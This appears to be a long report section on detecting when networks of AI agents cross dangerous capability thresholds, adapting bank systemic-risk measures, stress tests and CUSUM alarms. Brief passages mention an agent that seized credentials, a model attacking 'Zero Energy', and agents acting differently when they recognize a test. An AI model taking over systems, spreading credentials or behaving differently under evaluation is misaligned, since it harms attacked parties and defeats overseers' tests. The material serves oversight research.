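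In the June report, sessions in the coding product Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy on average than those in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest because they asked for different things. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both used the model Sonnet. So autonomy can rise without a change in the model, either because the software around it is better or because people who choose Claude Code are more willing to delegate.

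OpenAI estimates how often delegated work succeeds. The November installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on its researchers' use of coding agents. EconoTimes gives the figures for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also vary widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models.

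OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. If agents always completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones, raising the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72% would double the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But the bias may well run the other way, because OpenAI reported in September that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, which would make the published rise understate the agents' improvement.

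These figures all come from single companies. Public code repositories give a wider view, because coding agents leave visible traces there whichever company made them (Degueule, Hora and Zacchiroli, 2026, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics*). *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) found that code changes made with agents were larger than those by people alone, and that many of them added features or fixed bugs. This suggests that developers delegate substantial pieces of work. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs et al., 2025) used a classifier to recognize AI-written code in more than 30 million changes by 170,000 developers, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Neither study covers code that companies keep private.

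### Breadth

As a network becomes generally capable, its use should spread to more kinds of work. But breadth of use also depends on who the customers are. Computer and mathematical jobs account for about 30% of Claude usage, according to Anthropic, but 4% of US employment. If accountants started using Claude in large numbers, breadth would rise even if Claude had already been able to do their work for a year.

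Demand also varies with the time of year. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An observer who compared April with May might think people had stopped trusting Claude with their taxes. Comparing the same weeks in different years would avoid this error.

Anthropic also asked about 9,700 Claude users how many of their work tasks AI could do by itself, both today and next year. Nearly 6 in 10 chose a higher range for next year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. These are forecasts from frequent users, many of them programmers, so they don't show how far AI has spread through the workforce.

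OpenAI sorts its research agents' output into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Every category of work grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Growth in planning would be more informative than growth in coding for detecting a patchwork AGI, because a network that hires people counts as one only if its agents set the objectives.

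### Output, and how the indicators disagree

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's records to see when they adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been less reliable because many who appeared not to have adopted AI were using it privately.

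| Measure | Change after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +180% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Software releases | +30% |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. The same tools could therefore seem to have transformed programming or to have had no effect, depending on the measure.

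Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still review it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simplified example, suppose a single stage of production gives equal weight to AI output A and human effort H:

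output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%, the most any increase in A could achieve. Finished output would therefore differ little between an AI that doubled the work and one that multiplied it by ten.

A sudden rise in releases relative to commits might therefore be worth investigating, because it could mean that agents had begun reviewing code too, or that people had stopped checking it. Demirer and colleagues could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that companies build for their own use.

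Wilmers and colleagues found a similar bottleneck at Anthropic. Code per person, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed all rose as agent use spread. But reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the work week. The company also hired a smaller share of junior technical staff, though one company's hiring isn't evidence about employment in general.

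National employment figures would be a poor early warning sign. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030, treating AI's capability and how much it is used as separate inputs. Even in a scenario where AI roughly doubles economic growth, unemployment stays within its historical range.

### What else moves the figures

Productivity can fall even while a network is becoming more capable. Tomašev and colleagues point to the productivity J-curve, in which companies first spend heavily on reorganizing work and building infrastructure. This lowers measured productivity, and large gains come only later. Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year, and ten of them spend a year connecting agents to the company's systems. Output falls to $9 million with the same number of staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the ten then return to their old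 jobs and the agents add 20%, output rises to $12 million. The agents may have become much more capable during the year output fell. Reorganizing work is largely left out of economic statistics, although a new factory would be counted as investment.

Adoption also lags behind the best available models. Anthropic's most capable models handled 54% of Claude Code sessions in the June report, but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Average usage is therefore weak evidence of what the newest system can do.

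Hype can increase transaction volume even when agents have gained no new abilities. Hodge found that much of the x402 volume in late 2025 was speculation, a lot of it apparently in meme tokens (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes).

When people switch between products, use of one can fall while total use stays the same. In the week after OpenAI restricted internal work with Astra in August 2026, the computing power allocated to training experiments with models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. An increase in computing power for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Usage data for Astra would have shown a sharp decline just as OpenAI began to suspect it was dangerous.

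Price cuts also increase use, but they can make a network cross a threshold that includes a cost limit. The evaluator should therefore record price and success per attempt separately, then calculate what the network can do within that limit.

### Leading, coincident and lagging signs

A leading sign changes before a network gains an ability, a coincident sign changes at about the same time, and a lagging sign changes afterward.

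| Indicator group | Data from single companies | Wider data | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Agent hours and spending at OpenAI and Anthropic | x402 payments | Spending may lead, while payments probably lag |
| Delegation | Autonomy ratings and success rates | Agents' traces in public code | Roughly coincident, with a delay while users learn what to trust |
| Breadth | Claude use by occupation, OpenAI use by research phase | AI-written code by country | Lagging |
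| Output | Code, sales and contracts per employee | Releases, app use, productivity, employment | Lagging, often by a long way |

Spending can be an early signal because it pays for more agents and more attempts before anyone knows what they will achieve, though often nothing new will follow. The amount of work needed to connect agents may be a better early signal, since Tomašev and colleagues expect networks to grow dense when it falls. A regular survey could track this by asking companies how many hours they needed to connect their latest agent to another company's.

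Anthropic describes itself as a possible leading indicator for the economy. That seems reasonable for work and hiring, because other companies may adopt the same tools later. But its internal figures describe abilities its agents already have.

### Abilities that leave no economic trace

A dangerous ability can be so cheap to use that it doesn't show up in spending data. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for taking over Zero Energy was $168, about 7% of what the median OpenAI researcher used in a day in October. A hundred such attacks would cost as much as one researcher's use over seven working days, which is too little to notice in almost any total.

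A developer may also find an ability before selling access to the model, as OpenAI did with Astra. No customer had used that ability, so there were no sales or productivity gains to measure. After release, criminals have strong reasons to hide a successful attack and may run it on stolen accounts, so the first visible economic effect could be the victims' losses. Economic data are therefore more useful for noticing general capability, which many people would want to use openly, than for noticing a rare harmful skill.

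### Separating better agents from wider adoption

To tell whether agents have improved or people are simply using them more, an evaluator needs prices, usage and success rates for the same tasks over time.

| Price of the same work | Use | Success on fixed tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Up | Steady | Wider adoption, perhaps because of hype |
| Down | Up | Steady | Cheaper agents |
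| Steady | Steady | Up | Better agents that customers haven't yet adopted |
| Steady | Up | Up | Better agents already in use |

A company that knows the success rate for each kind of task can also correct for changes in what people delegate. If kind i makes up a share w of the tasks and agents complete a share s of them, the change in overall success is

Σ w̄ᵢ Δsᵢ + Σ s̄ᵢ Δwᵢ

Here Δ is the change between two dates, and a bar marks the average of the values at those dates. The first sum is the improvement on a constant mix of tasks, and the second is the effect of the changing mix. Suppose success rises from 50% to 70% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on unfamiliar ones, while the share of unfamiliar tasks rises from 40% to 60%. Overall success then rises from 34% to 46%. Improvement within each type of task adds 20 points, and the shift toward unfamiliar tasks subtracts 8. OpenAI could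 publish this breakdown for the rise from 23% to 46%.

Outsiders could collect some of this evidence by ordering the same set of harmless tasks from commercial agent services each month and recording the price, the time taken and the success rate. To learn about networks, they would buy each task twice at the same price, once from a service that uses a single agent and once from one that uses a group. If the groups outperformed the single agents by a growing margin, that would be evidence of collective capability that total usage figures could not provide.

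The task set would need regular additions, because agents may come to solve nearly all of it, and it would then stop showing further progress. Keeping ahead of the agents is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming more difficult to measure, even for METR.

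## What financial systemic-risk measurement offers

Bank regulators faced a similar measurement problem before the financial crisis of 2007–09. They mostly examined banks one at a time, and a bank could look sound while depending on others that were about to fail. *CoVaR*, a 2011 blog post by Adrian and Brunnermeier, describes how distress spread from investment vehicles to deposit-taking banks and then to investment banks. Systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one or more institutions will destabilize the whole system. Economists have since developed dozens of ways to measure it, and some could help evaluators of agent networks.

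### Measures of extreme outcomes

Banks often describe their own risk with value at risk (VaR), a loss they expect to exceed only rarely. A bank with a weekly 95% VaR of 8% loses more than 8% in one week out of 20. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system when one bank is in a particular state. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, the full paper, compare the system's VaR when a bank is in distress with its VaR when that bank is having a median week. They estimate the difference from weekly share prices:

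ΔCoVaR = β × (VaR₉₅ − VaR₅₀)

Here β is how much the system's extreme losses rise for each percentage point the bank loses. If β is 0.5 and the bank loses 8% in a distressed week and nothing in a median one, the system's VaR is four percentage points higher when the bank is in distress.

For agents, the evaluator would look at unusually high scores instead of unusually large losses. In an invented example, a network's 95th-percentile task score is 60 with one component in its usual state and 78 after someone upgrades that component. The component's conditional effect is 78 − 60 = 18 points. The average score might rise much less, say from 40 to 42, if the upgrade helped in only a few runs. Those few runs matter if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognize a success.

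The evaluator needs many runs in each state to measure this effect. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, then 100 runs in each state estimate the difference with a standard error of about three points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 18 points. Detecting an effect of three points would take about 400 runs in each state, which would cost about $134,000 at the $168 per run used in earlier estimates.

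Logs of ordinary use would rarely contain enough data for this kind of estimate. Adrian and Brunnermeier required at least 260 weeks of share prices for each institution, and the worst 5% of their 42-year sample came to only 110 weeks. A bank has many good and bad weeks, but a component may get a particular upgrade only once, perhaps on the same day as several other changes. Adrian and Brunnermeier also warn that ΔCoVaR doesn't establish causes, because a shock to the whole economy can hurt a bank and the system together. Unlike a bank regulator, an evaluator with a saved copy of a network can avoid this problem by changing one component and nothing else.

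ΔCoVaR is also useful for handling copies. If a large bank splits into identical smaller ones, each has the same ΔCoVaR as the original because they all get into trouble together. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such banks "systemic as a herd". Suppose a network has 1,000 copies of one model. Upgrading a single copy might change nothing, but the supplier would normally upgrade them all. The logs would then show the full 18-point effect for every copy. Adding these up would give 18,000 points, so the evaluator should count the shared model as one component.

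It also matters whether a measure tracks the system's effect on a member or the member's effect on the system. A venture capital firm will probably do badly in a financial crisis, but its own troubles won't cause one. Similarly, a weak agent may do much better work when it joins a strong network, but that doesn't mean it makes the network stronger.

SRISK asks how much capital a bank would lack in a crisis. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, define a crisis as a fall of more than 10% in the stock market within a month. For a bank with debt D and shares worth W,

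SRISK = kD − (1 − k)W(1 − L)

where k is the share of its assets the bank should hold as capital, which they set at 8%, and L is the share of W it would lose in the crisis. With debt of $100 billion and shares worth $10 billion, a bank has $1.2 billion more capital than it needs. If its shares lose 20% in a crisis, it will be $0.64 billion short. To get a total for the system, Brownlees and Engle add up the shortfalls and ignore banks with a surplus, because healthy banks are unlikely to make their spare capital available to failing ones.

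For AI agents, the equivalent of a financial crisis could be the release of a much stronger model that many networks would adopt. Suppose a network scores 60, the threshold is 70, and earlier releases raised the scores of similar networks by about 15 points. The evaluator would expect the next release to raise this network's score to about 75, which is over the threshold, and could prepare beforehand.

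However, an average forecast can hide the danger. According to a Federal Reserve note (2020), SRISK generally understates expected shortfalls. For example, if a bank would be $10 billion short in half of all crises and have $12 billion to spare in the other half, its average surplus is $1 billion, even though it fails in half of them. Likewise, if a new model is equally likely to add 0 or 16 points to the network's score of 60, the average forecast is 68, but there is a 50% chance that the network will cross the threshold of 70.

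### Measures that follow losses through a network

Share prices show that institutions' fortunes are related but not how losses pass between them. Clearing models use the actual debts. In these models, as the World Federation of Exchanges' *Clearing financial networks* describes them, each institution either pays its debts in full or divides everything it receives among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, proved that a set of payments consistent with such rules always exists and gave an efficient method for finding it.

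Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $100 million, and B owes Bank C the same amount. A has only $60 million, and B has $20 million of its own. A pays B $60 million, and B then pays C $80 million. Both A and B default, but A's $40 million shortfall costs C only $20 million because B's own money covers the rest.

The same method could trace failures through an agent network, for example to find which jobs would stop if one agent went offline. The proportional rule works for debts because 80% of the money is worth 80% as much, but it doesn't suit most of what agents exchange. An agent that receives 80% of a password may have nothing useful.

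DebtRank also measures damage that stops short of default. It needs each bank's capital and its loans to the others. According to *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025), the share of capital that bank j has lost, h, changes in each round to

hⱼ(t+1) = min{1, hⱼ(t) + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ [hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(t−1)]}

where W is the share of its capital that bank j would lose if bank i failed completely. If A fails and B has lent A an amount equal to half its capital, B loses 50%. If C has lent B an amount equal to 40% of its own capital, C loses 20%. Neither B nor C defaults, so a count of defaults would miss their losses. If A, B and C hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the system's capital, A's failure destroys 69% of the total. The 2012 original also stops distress from crossing the same link twice, because otherwise it could circulate around a loop forever, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains.

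An evaluator could use the same equation to follow an improvement through a network, with h as the share of an agent's possible improvement that it has achieved. But a discovery can pass from agent to agent without shrinking, unlike losses, which usually shrink as they pass from bank to bank. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's post gave hundreds of others working credentials. Every link that carries such a post has a W of 1, so the calculation only shows which agents could read it. An evaluator could learn this more easily from a list of permissions.

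DebtRank may still help an operator decide which links to restrict. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes simulations in which Poledna and Thurner taxed loans between banks according to how much each loan added to systemic risk. This tax made large cascades less likely without reducing credit to the economy, whereas a tax based only on loan size did reduce credit. By analogy, an operator who cuts the busiest links in an agent network may stop a lot of harmless work and leave the dangerous combination intact.

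### When dense links help and when they hurt

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed in 2015 that dense links between banks can make a system safer under small shocks but more fragile under large ones. As a simplified example, suppose one of ten banks fails and the banks linked to it share the loss equally. Each bank can absorb a loss of 10.

| Loss to share | All ten banks linked | Two separate groups of five |
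|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 each, no more failures | 7.5 each, no more failures |
| 75 | 8.3 each, no more failures | 18.8 each, four more failures |
| 120 | 13.3 each, nine more failures | 30 each, four more failures |

The extra links save four banks when the loss is 75, but when it is 120 they bring down five banks that would otherwise have survived.

Errors in an agent network may behave similarly. A well-connected group has more chances to notice and correct one agent's mistake, but a mistake that convinces most of the agents that read it will spread further. Gains in ability are different because sharing doesn't divide them. If one agent gives a password to nine others, all ten have the whole password. So even though dense links can absorb a small loss, there is no reason to expect them to absorb a small gain in ability.

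### Scorecards and shares of the total risk

International regulators use a scorecard to decide which banks are important enough to need extra capital. The scorecard, set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, gives equal weight to five categories. In each, a bank's score depends on its share of the total for all the large banks in the sample. The categories have rough counterparts in an agent network.

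| Category | What it covers for banks | Possible measure for a component |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans and other exposures | Share of the network's tasks or tokens |
| Interconnectedness | Lending and borrowing among financial firms | Number of components that use its output |
| Substitutability | Services that few others provide, such as payments | Fall in the network's score after the others have had time to adapt to its removal |
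| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | Number of tools and permissions it can combine |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | Number of owners and countries it connects |

A regulator could fill in most of this table from company records without running the network. An orchestrator would often score high on interconnectedness because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, it could in principle deal with every other agent directly, without layers of management.

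The equal weights are harder to justify for agents. Suppose one component has 25% of the total in every category, so its score is 25%. Another has 90% of the total for substitutability and 2% in each of the other four categories, for a score of just under 20%. The first ranks higher, although the second may be the only component the network can't replace. An evaluator should look at any component with a very high score in one category, whatever its average.

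A scorecard ranks banks but doesn't show how much each one contributes to the total risk. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed using Shapley values to divide a measure of the system's extreme losses among the banks.

The same approach works for high scores. Suppose component A alone has a 95th-percentile score of 50, component B alone has 20, and the two together have 78. Removing A lowers the score by 58 points and removing B lowers it by 28, for a total of 86, which is more than the network's whole score. The Shapley values are 54 and 24, which add up to 78. The calculation takes much less work for banks, because an economist can estimate any group's losses from the banks' sizes, their chances of default and the correlations between them, while an evaluator has to run each group of agents.

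### Stress tests in reverse

In an ordinary stress test, regulators describe a severe recession and use each bank's accounts to calculate how much capital it would have left and whether it would survive. An evaluator could similarly give an agent network a better model, ten times the budget or access to a new database, and see whether the network crosses a threshold.

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and looks for events that could cause it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that this is most useful when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they consider normal for AI agents. For a capability threshold, the evaluator would look for the smallest or cheapest set of changes that pushes the network past it.

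Suppose a network succeeds 60% of the time and the threshold is 90%. In tests on a saved copy, a better orchestrator raises the rate to 75%, a shared memory to 70% and a larger budget to 65%. But if the orchestrator and the memory together raise it to 92%, the network is only two changes from the threshold. An evaluator who tested one change at a time would have found a gap of at least 15 points and probably felt reassured. Ten possible changes give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so an evaluator could reasonably test all the pairs but might have to choose among the larger sets.

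The result is a list of specific changes to watch for, which is more useful than a score of 60% alone. The list is still incomplete, because it includes only changes that someone has thought of. Agents may also behave differently if they recognize a test, a problem that Nagaraj and Lee say has no equivalent in banking.

### Applying the tools to AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, have made the most detailed attempt to adapt bank-risk methods to agents. They start with the formula banks use for expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the money lost in a default, and the amount at risk. Their version for agents is

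expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts an agent can change. Multiplying the averages for a harmful action's likelihood, irreversibility and blast radius would be misleading, because one attack on an agent can raise all three at once. In a simulation with invented parameters, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Only 3% of episodes involved such an attack, but they made up 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

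Using many agents doesn't spread the risk if they all run the same model. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than ten agents fail on the same day is less than one in 100 million. If every failure comes from a fault in the shared model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, even agents with no model in common can fail together if they rely more on one another's judgment when under stress.

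Their main conclusion is that only prevention, not monitoring, can remove the risk of irreversible harm across a whole system. This rests largely on the assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action in time, but human approval before a payment or a deletion could do so in some cases. The argument also concerns catching a harmful act as it happens. Detecting months earlier that a network has become capable of the act is different, and could help an operator decide which permissions to remove.

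*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) placed groups of agents in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding campaigns, where each agent's decision changed the conditions for the rest, and found that the groups could become financially fragile. A bank run can happen even if every depositor is only trying to protect their own money, so the result is evidence about propensity rather than capability. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) classifies systemic risks from interacting agents, but considers only events that damage all or much of a system. A network that had just learned to break into hospitals would fall outside that classification until it did some damage.

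### How well the originals work

The evidence that these measures work in finance is encouraging but limited. SRISK ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the largest contributors to systemic risk as early as the first quarter of 2005. Brownlees and Engle also found that rises in total SRISK predicted falls in industrial production and rises in unemployment over the next year. But they designed the measure after the crisis, when it was known which firms had failed, so the 2005 ranking is weaker evidence than a forecast made at the time.

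Adrian and Brunnermeier found that current market data can be misleading because risk builds up while markets are calm. They therefore made a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR, which uses characteristics such as a bank's size and debt. With data up to the end of 2006, this version would have predicted more than a third of the variation in ΔCoVaR among institutions during the financial crisis. This shows that it can predict later values of ΔCoVaR, but not that it can predict the crisis itself.

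Bisias, Flood and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics*, described 31 measures and noted that nobody had tested any of them outside the then-recent financial crisis. They also warned against relying on a single measure, since the next crisis might start in a way that measure doesn't cover.

*Systemic risk and the macroeconomy* (Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt, 2016) provided a stronger test, examining 19 measures over several decades in the United States and Europe. Indexes that combined the measures predicted later economic shocks in data that had not been used to build them. But according to Chicago Booth's *How to forecast an economic meltdown*, neither the index nor its components were much use for forecasting dramatic upswings. This is a caution for evaluators of AI agents, who are looking for gains, because a measure that gives good warning of a collapse may give no warning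 of a sudden improvement.

### What carries over to agent networks

Financial regulators have several advantages over evaluators of agent networks. Banks' losses are all in money, so regulators can add them up, but no one can sensibly add a network's score for hacking to its score for biology. Banks also publish accounts, and investors' trading produces a new estimate of each bank's value every day. Regulators can study past crises too, whereas a patchwork AGI has no comparable history. Crises are rare in any one country, but Bisias and colleagues cite figures of about three or four a year worldwide, mostly in developing economies.

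Regulators want the banking system to keep working when one bank fails, but a network of agents that is attacking hospitals is more dangerous if it can survive the loss of a member. A high substitutability score, which means a member is hard to replace, therefore marks a bank that regulators need to protect, but an agent that an operator may want to remove.

These differences rule out measures that depend on years of market prices and make it hard to justify a single total for systemic capability. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents have no equivalent of bank capital. A bank can hold capital against many kinds of loss, but no reserve can restore the secrecy of stolen data.

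The experimental methods carry over best. Evaluators can run reverse stress tests on a saved copy of a network and measure how one component changes the network's highest scores. They can do this without a history of crises, and with better control over causes than economists have. Scorecards can help them choose which components to test first.

Reporting rules may be as valuable as the measures. After the crisis, the US Congress created the Office of Financial Research to help regulators measure threats to the financial system, and Bisias and colleagues suggest that the most useful measures may need confidential data that only regulators can obtain. The same is probably true of agent networks that span several companies. If companies had to report which models their agents run on, which outside agents they exchange work with and which files they share, a regulator could find common dependencies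 that no single company can see. The reports would show which companies need to take part in a joint test, though they would not measure what the networks can do.

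## Turning indicators into an alarm

An evaluator with test scores, usage figures or company reports still has to decide when they justify a closer test, a restriction or a halt. An alarm is a rule, set in advance, for making that decision. A false alarm is one that goes off when the network hasn't crossed the threshold, and a missed crossing is one that never triggers the alarm. The detection delay is the time between a crossing and the alarm. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer crossings and goes off sooner, but it also produces more false alarms.

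### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a network has a 1% chance of crossing a threshold in a given month. Its alarm catches 90% of crossings and sounds falsely in 5% of the months without one. In 1,000 such months there would be about 10 crossings, and the alarm would catch 9 of them. It would also sound in about 50 of the other 990 months. The chance that a sounding alarm is right is therefore only about 15%:

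(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.154

The result depends heavily on the 1% base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same alarm would be right 2% of the times it went off, and at 5% it would be right 49% of the time. Nobody knows the true base rate for agent networks, so an evaluator should calculate this percentage for a range of base rates.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates and both alarms sound, the chance of a real crossing rises to 77%. But requiring both alarms means missing 19% of crossings instead of 10%.

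Correlated indicators add much less evidence than independent ones. A wave of new customers could raise both spending and the number of agents without changing the network's ability. Suppose the second alarm sounds in 95% of the months when the first is right, but also in half of the months when the first is wrong. When both alarms sound, the chance of a crossing is then only 26%. After a rise in usage, a direct test on a saved copy of the network is therefore more useful than more usage data.

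How sure the evaluator needs to be depends on the cost of acting. If acting in time would prevent harm worth L, an action that costs c is worthwhile when the probability of a crossing is above c/L. If L is $1 million, a halt that costs $500,000 is worthwhile above 50%. A reliable test of ten tasks, with 29 runs each at the earlier estimate of $168 per run, costs about $49,000, so it is worthwhile above about 5%. One alarm would justify the test, and two independent alarms would justify the halt. But if L is $100 million, the halt is worthwhile above 0.5%, which is less than the 1% probability before any alarm. For the worst harms, the decision may depend more on the estimate of L than on the indicators.

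### Adding up weak evidence

An alarm that looks only at the latest score ignores a run of slightly high scores. Cumulative-sum detection, or CUSUM, adds them up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is how far the latest score is above its usual level, in standard deviations. The evaluator subtracts an allowance k each time, which tends to pull the total S back to zero when the scores show only ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when S goes above h. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting k to half the size of the shift the evaluator wants to detect. If the observations are independent and follow known distributions, no other rule with the same interval between false alarms detects that shift sooner on average.

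For example, suppose a network averages 60 on a weekly test, with a standard deviation of 4, and then scores 62, 66, 64, 68, 66 and 70. With k = 0.5, the weekly values of S are 0, 1, 1.5, 3, 4 and 6, so an alarm set at h = 5 sounds in the sixth week. An alarm set at a fixed limit of three standard deviations above the average, or 72, would not have sounded.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the two rules. Both versions also watch for falls in the score.

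| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average observations until a fixed three-deviation limit sounds | Average observations until CUSUM sounds (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than a Shewhart chart and large ones a little more slowly, so engineers often run both. The same combination would suit an agent network, which might improve slowly as it gains memories or suddenly when it gets a new orchestrator.

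Raising h reduces false alarms much faster than it adds delay. In Bourazas's tables for a CUSUM that watches only for rises, with k = 0.5, increasing h from 2.2 to 5.1 lengthens the average time to a false alarm from 50 observations to 1,000. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation only doubles, from about 5 observations to 10, by the approximation in the same lecture. With weekly tests, the evaluator would go from one false alarm a year to one every 19 years, and would detect a real shift of that size about five weeks later.

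That five-week delay could matter, since the attack on Hugging Face took only a few days. Hourly measurements would shorten it, but scores from successive hours tend to be similar, especially if agents keep notes. In one of Bourazas's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between successive observations cuts the average time to a false alarm from 200 observations to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each score from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

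Setting an average interval between false alarms also doesn't limit the chance of ever having one. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), some researchers limit that chance instead, which often delays detection. That stricter standard seems right for an automatic halt that would do lasting damage, while an average interval is good enough for an alarm that only triggers a test.

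A better indicator can help more than a better alarm rule. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared ways to detect when a language model starts making things up. At equal false-alarm rates, replacing a simple score with a better one cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the better scores with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5.

### When there is no clear moment of crossing

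CUSUM compares scores with a usual level, which a steadily improving network doesn't have. If the evaluator always compares the network with its launch score, the alarm will keep sounding without adding information. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes adjusting the threshold h automatically to hold false alarms at a chosen rate, but such a rule might miss slow growth because each new level of ability would come to count as normal.

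Trend monitoring uses the growth rate instead. If a network scores 40 and gains two points a month, it should reach a threshold of 70 in 15 months. If the true growth rate is between 1.5 and 2.5 points a month, the network could reach the threshold in 12 to 20 months. An operator who needs six months to prepare safeguards should therefore start by month six, rather than wait for agreement on exactly when the network crosses the threshold.

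The evaluator can also apply CUSUM to the gap between the actual score and the trend. Suppose growth rises from two points a month to three, and the standard deviation is four points. Ignoring random variation, the gap widens by one point a month. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would raise the alarm after eight months, but the score would not reach a fixed limit of three standard deviations above the trend until month 12.

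A trend gives no warning of a sudden jump, and the early-warning signs of a tipping point can also be absent. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes combining trends with fixed thresholds for AI used inside the companies that develop it. Measurements over recent weeks or months set the basic level of precaution, while a failed danger test tightens controls immediately. The same arrangement is sensible for networks, with a fixed threshold for the danger itself and a trend to estimate how much time is left.

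### Testing effort and delay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled how the amount of testing affects missed crossings and delays. They put danger on a single scale and gave the tests a sensitivity r at each level. If r is constant, the chance that tests have still missed a crossing when the system is d levels past the threshold is

e^(−rd)

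With r = 0.5, that chance is 61% after one level and 8% after five. In an example where danger rises by one level per time step, quadrupling the sensitivity cuts the expected delay from 1.5 steps to 0.5.

The results were much worse when testing became sparse just above the threshold. With the less sensitive tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rose from just under 10% to 40%. When Bova and colleagues placed the threshold higher, where testing was already sparse, the chance was over 80% even for the evaluator who tested more at lower levels. An evaluator therefore needs some tests that are harder than the threshold requires. But if all the tests were that hard, the evaluator wouldn't see the system approaching the threshold, so Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing effort between harder tests and tests near the system's current level.

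Competition can undo this. Bova and colleagues expect developers in a race to spend less on new tests, so early results look accurate but later ones become outdated. Developers may also dismiss a real warning as a false alarm when a deadline is near.

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real tests. The model also assumes no false positives, so it can't show how many false alarms extra testing would cause. A single scale of danger is especially doubtful for a network, which may gain a serious ability in one field while remaining weak in others.

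### Triggers and graduated responses

Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic triggers for a market of AI agents. Each trigger could fire for a harmless reason, and an evaluator could often check for one quickly.

| Trigger | Possible harmless cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Success on benchmark tasks suddenly rises | Agents have stored the answers | Use new tasks |
| One group takes a growing share of computing power | A large ordinary job | Compare its use with the job's stated needs |
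| An agent rapidly creates new agents | A surge in customers | Compare new agents with new orders |
| Agents trade with one another much more often | Lower prices | Compare with similar groups that got the same prices |
| Agents produce new tools unusually fast | An old program split into smaller parts | Test whether the tools make new tasks possible |

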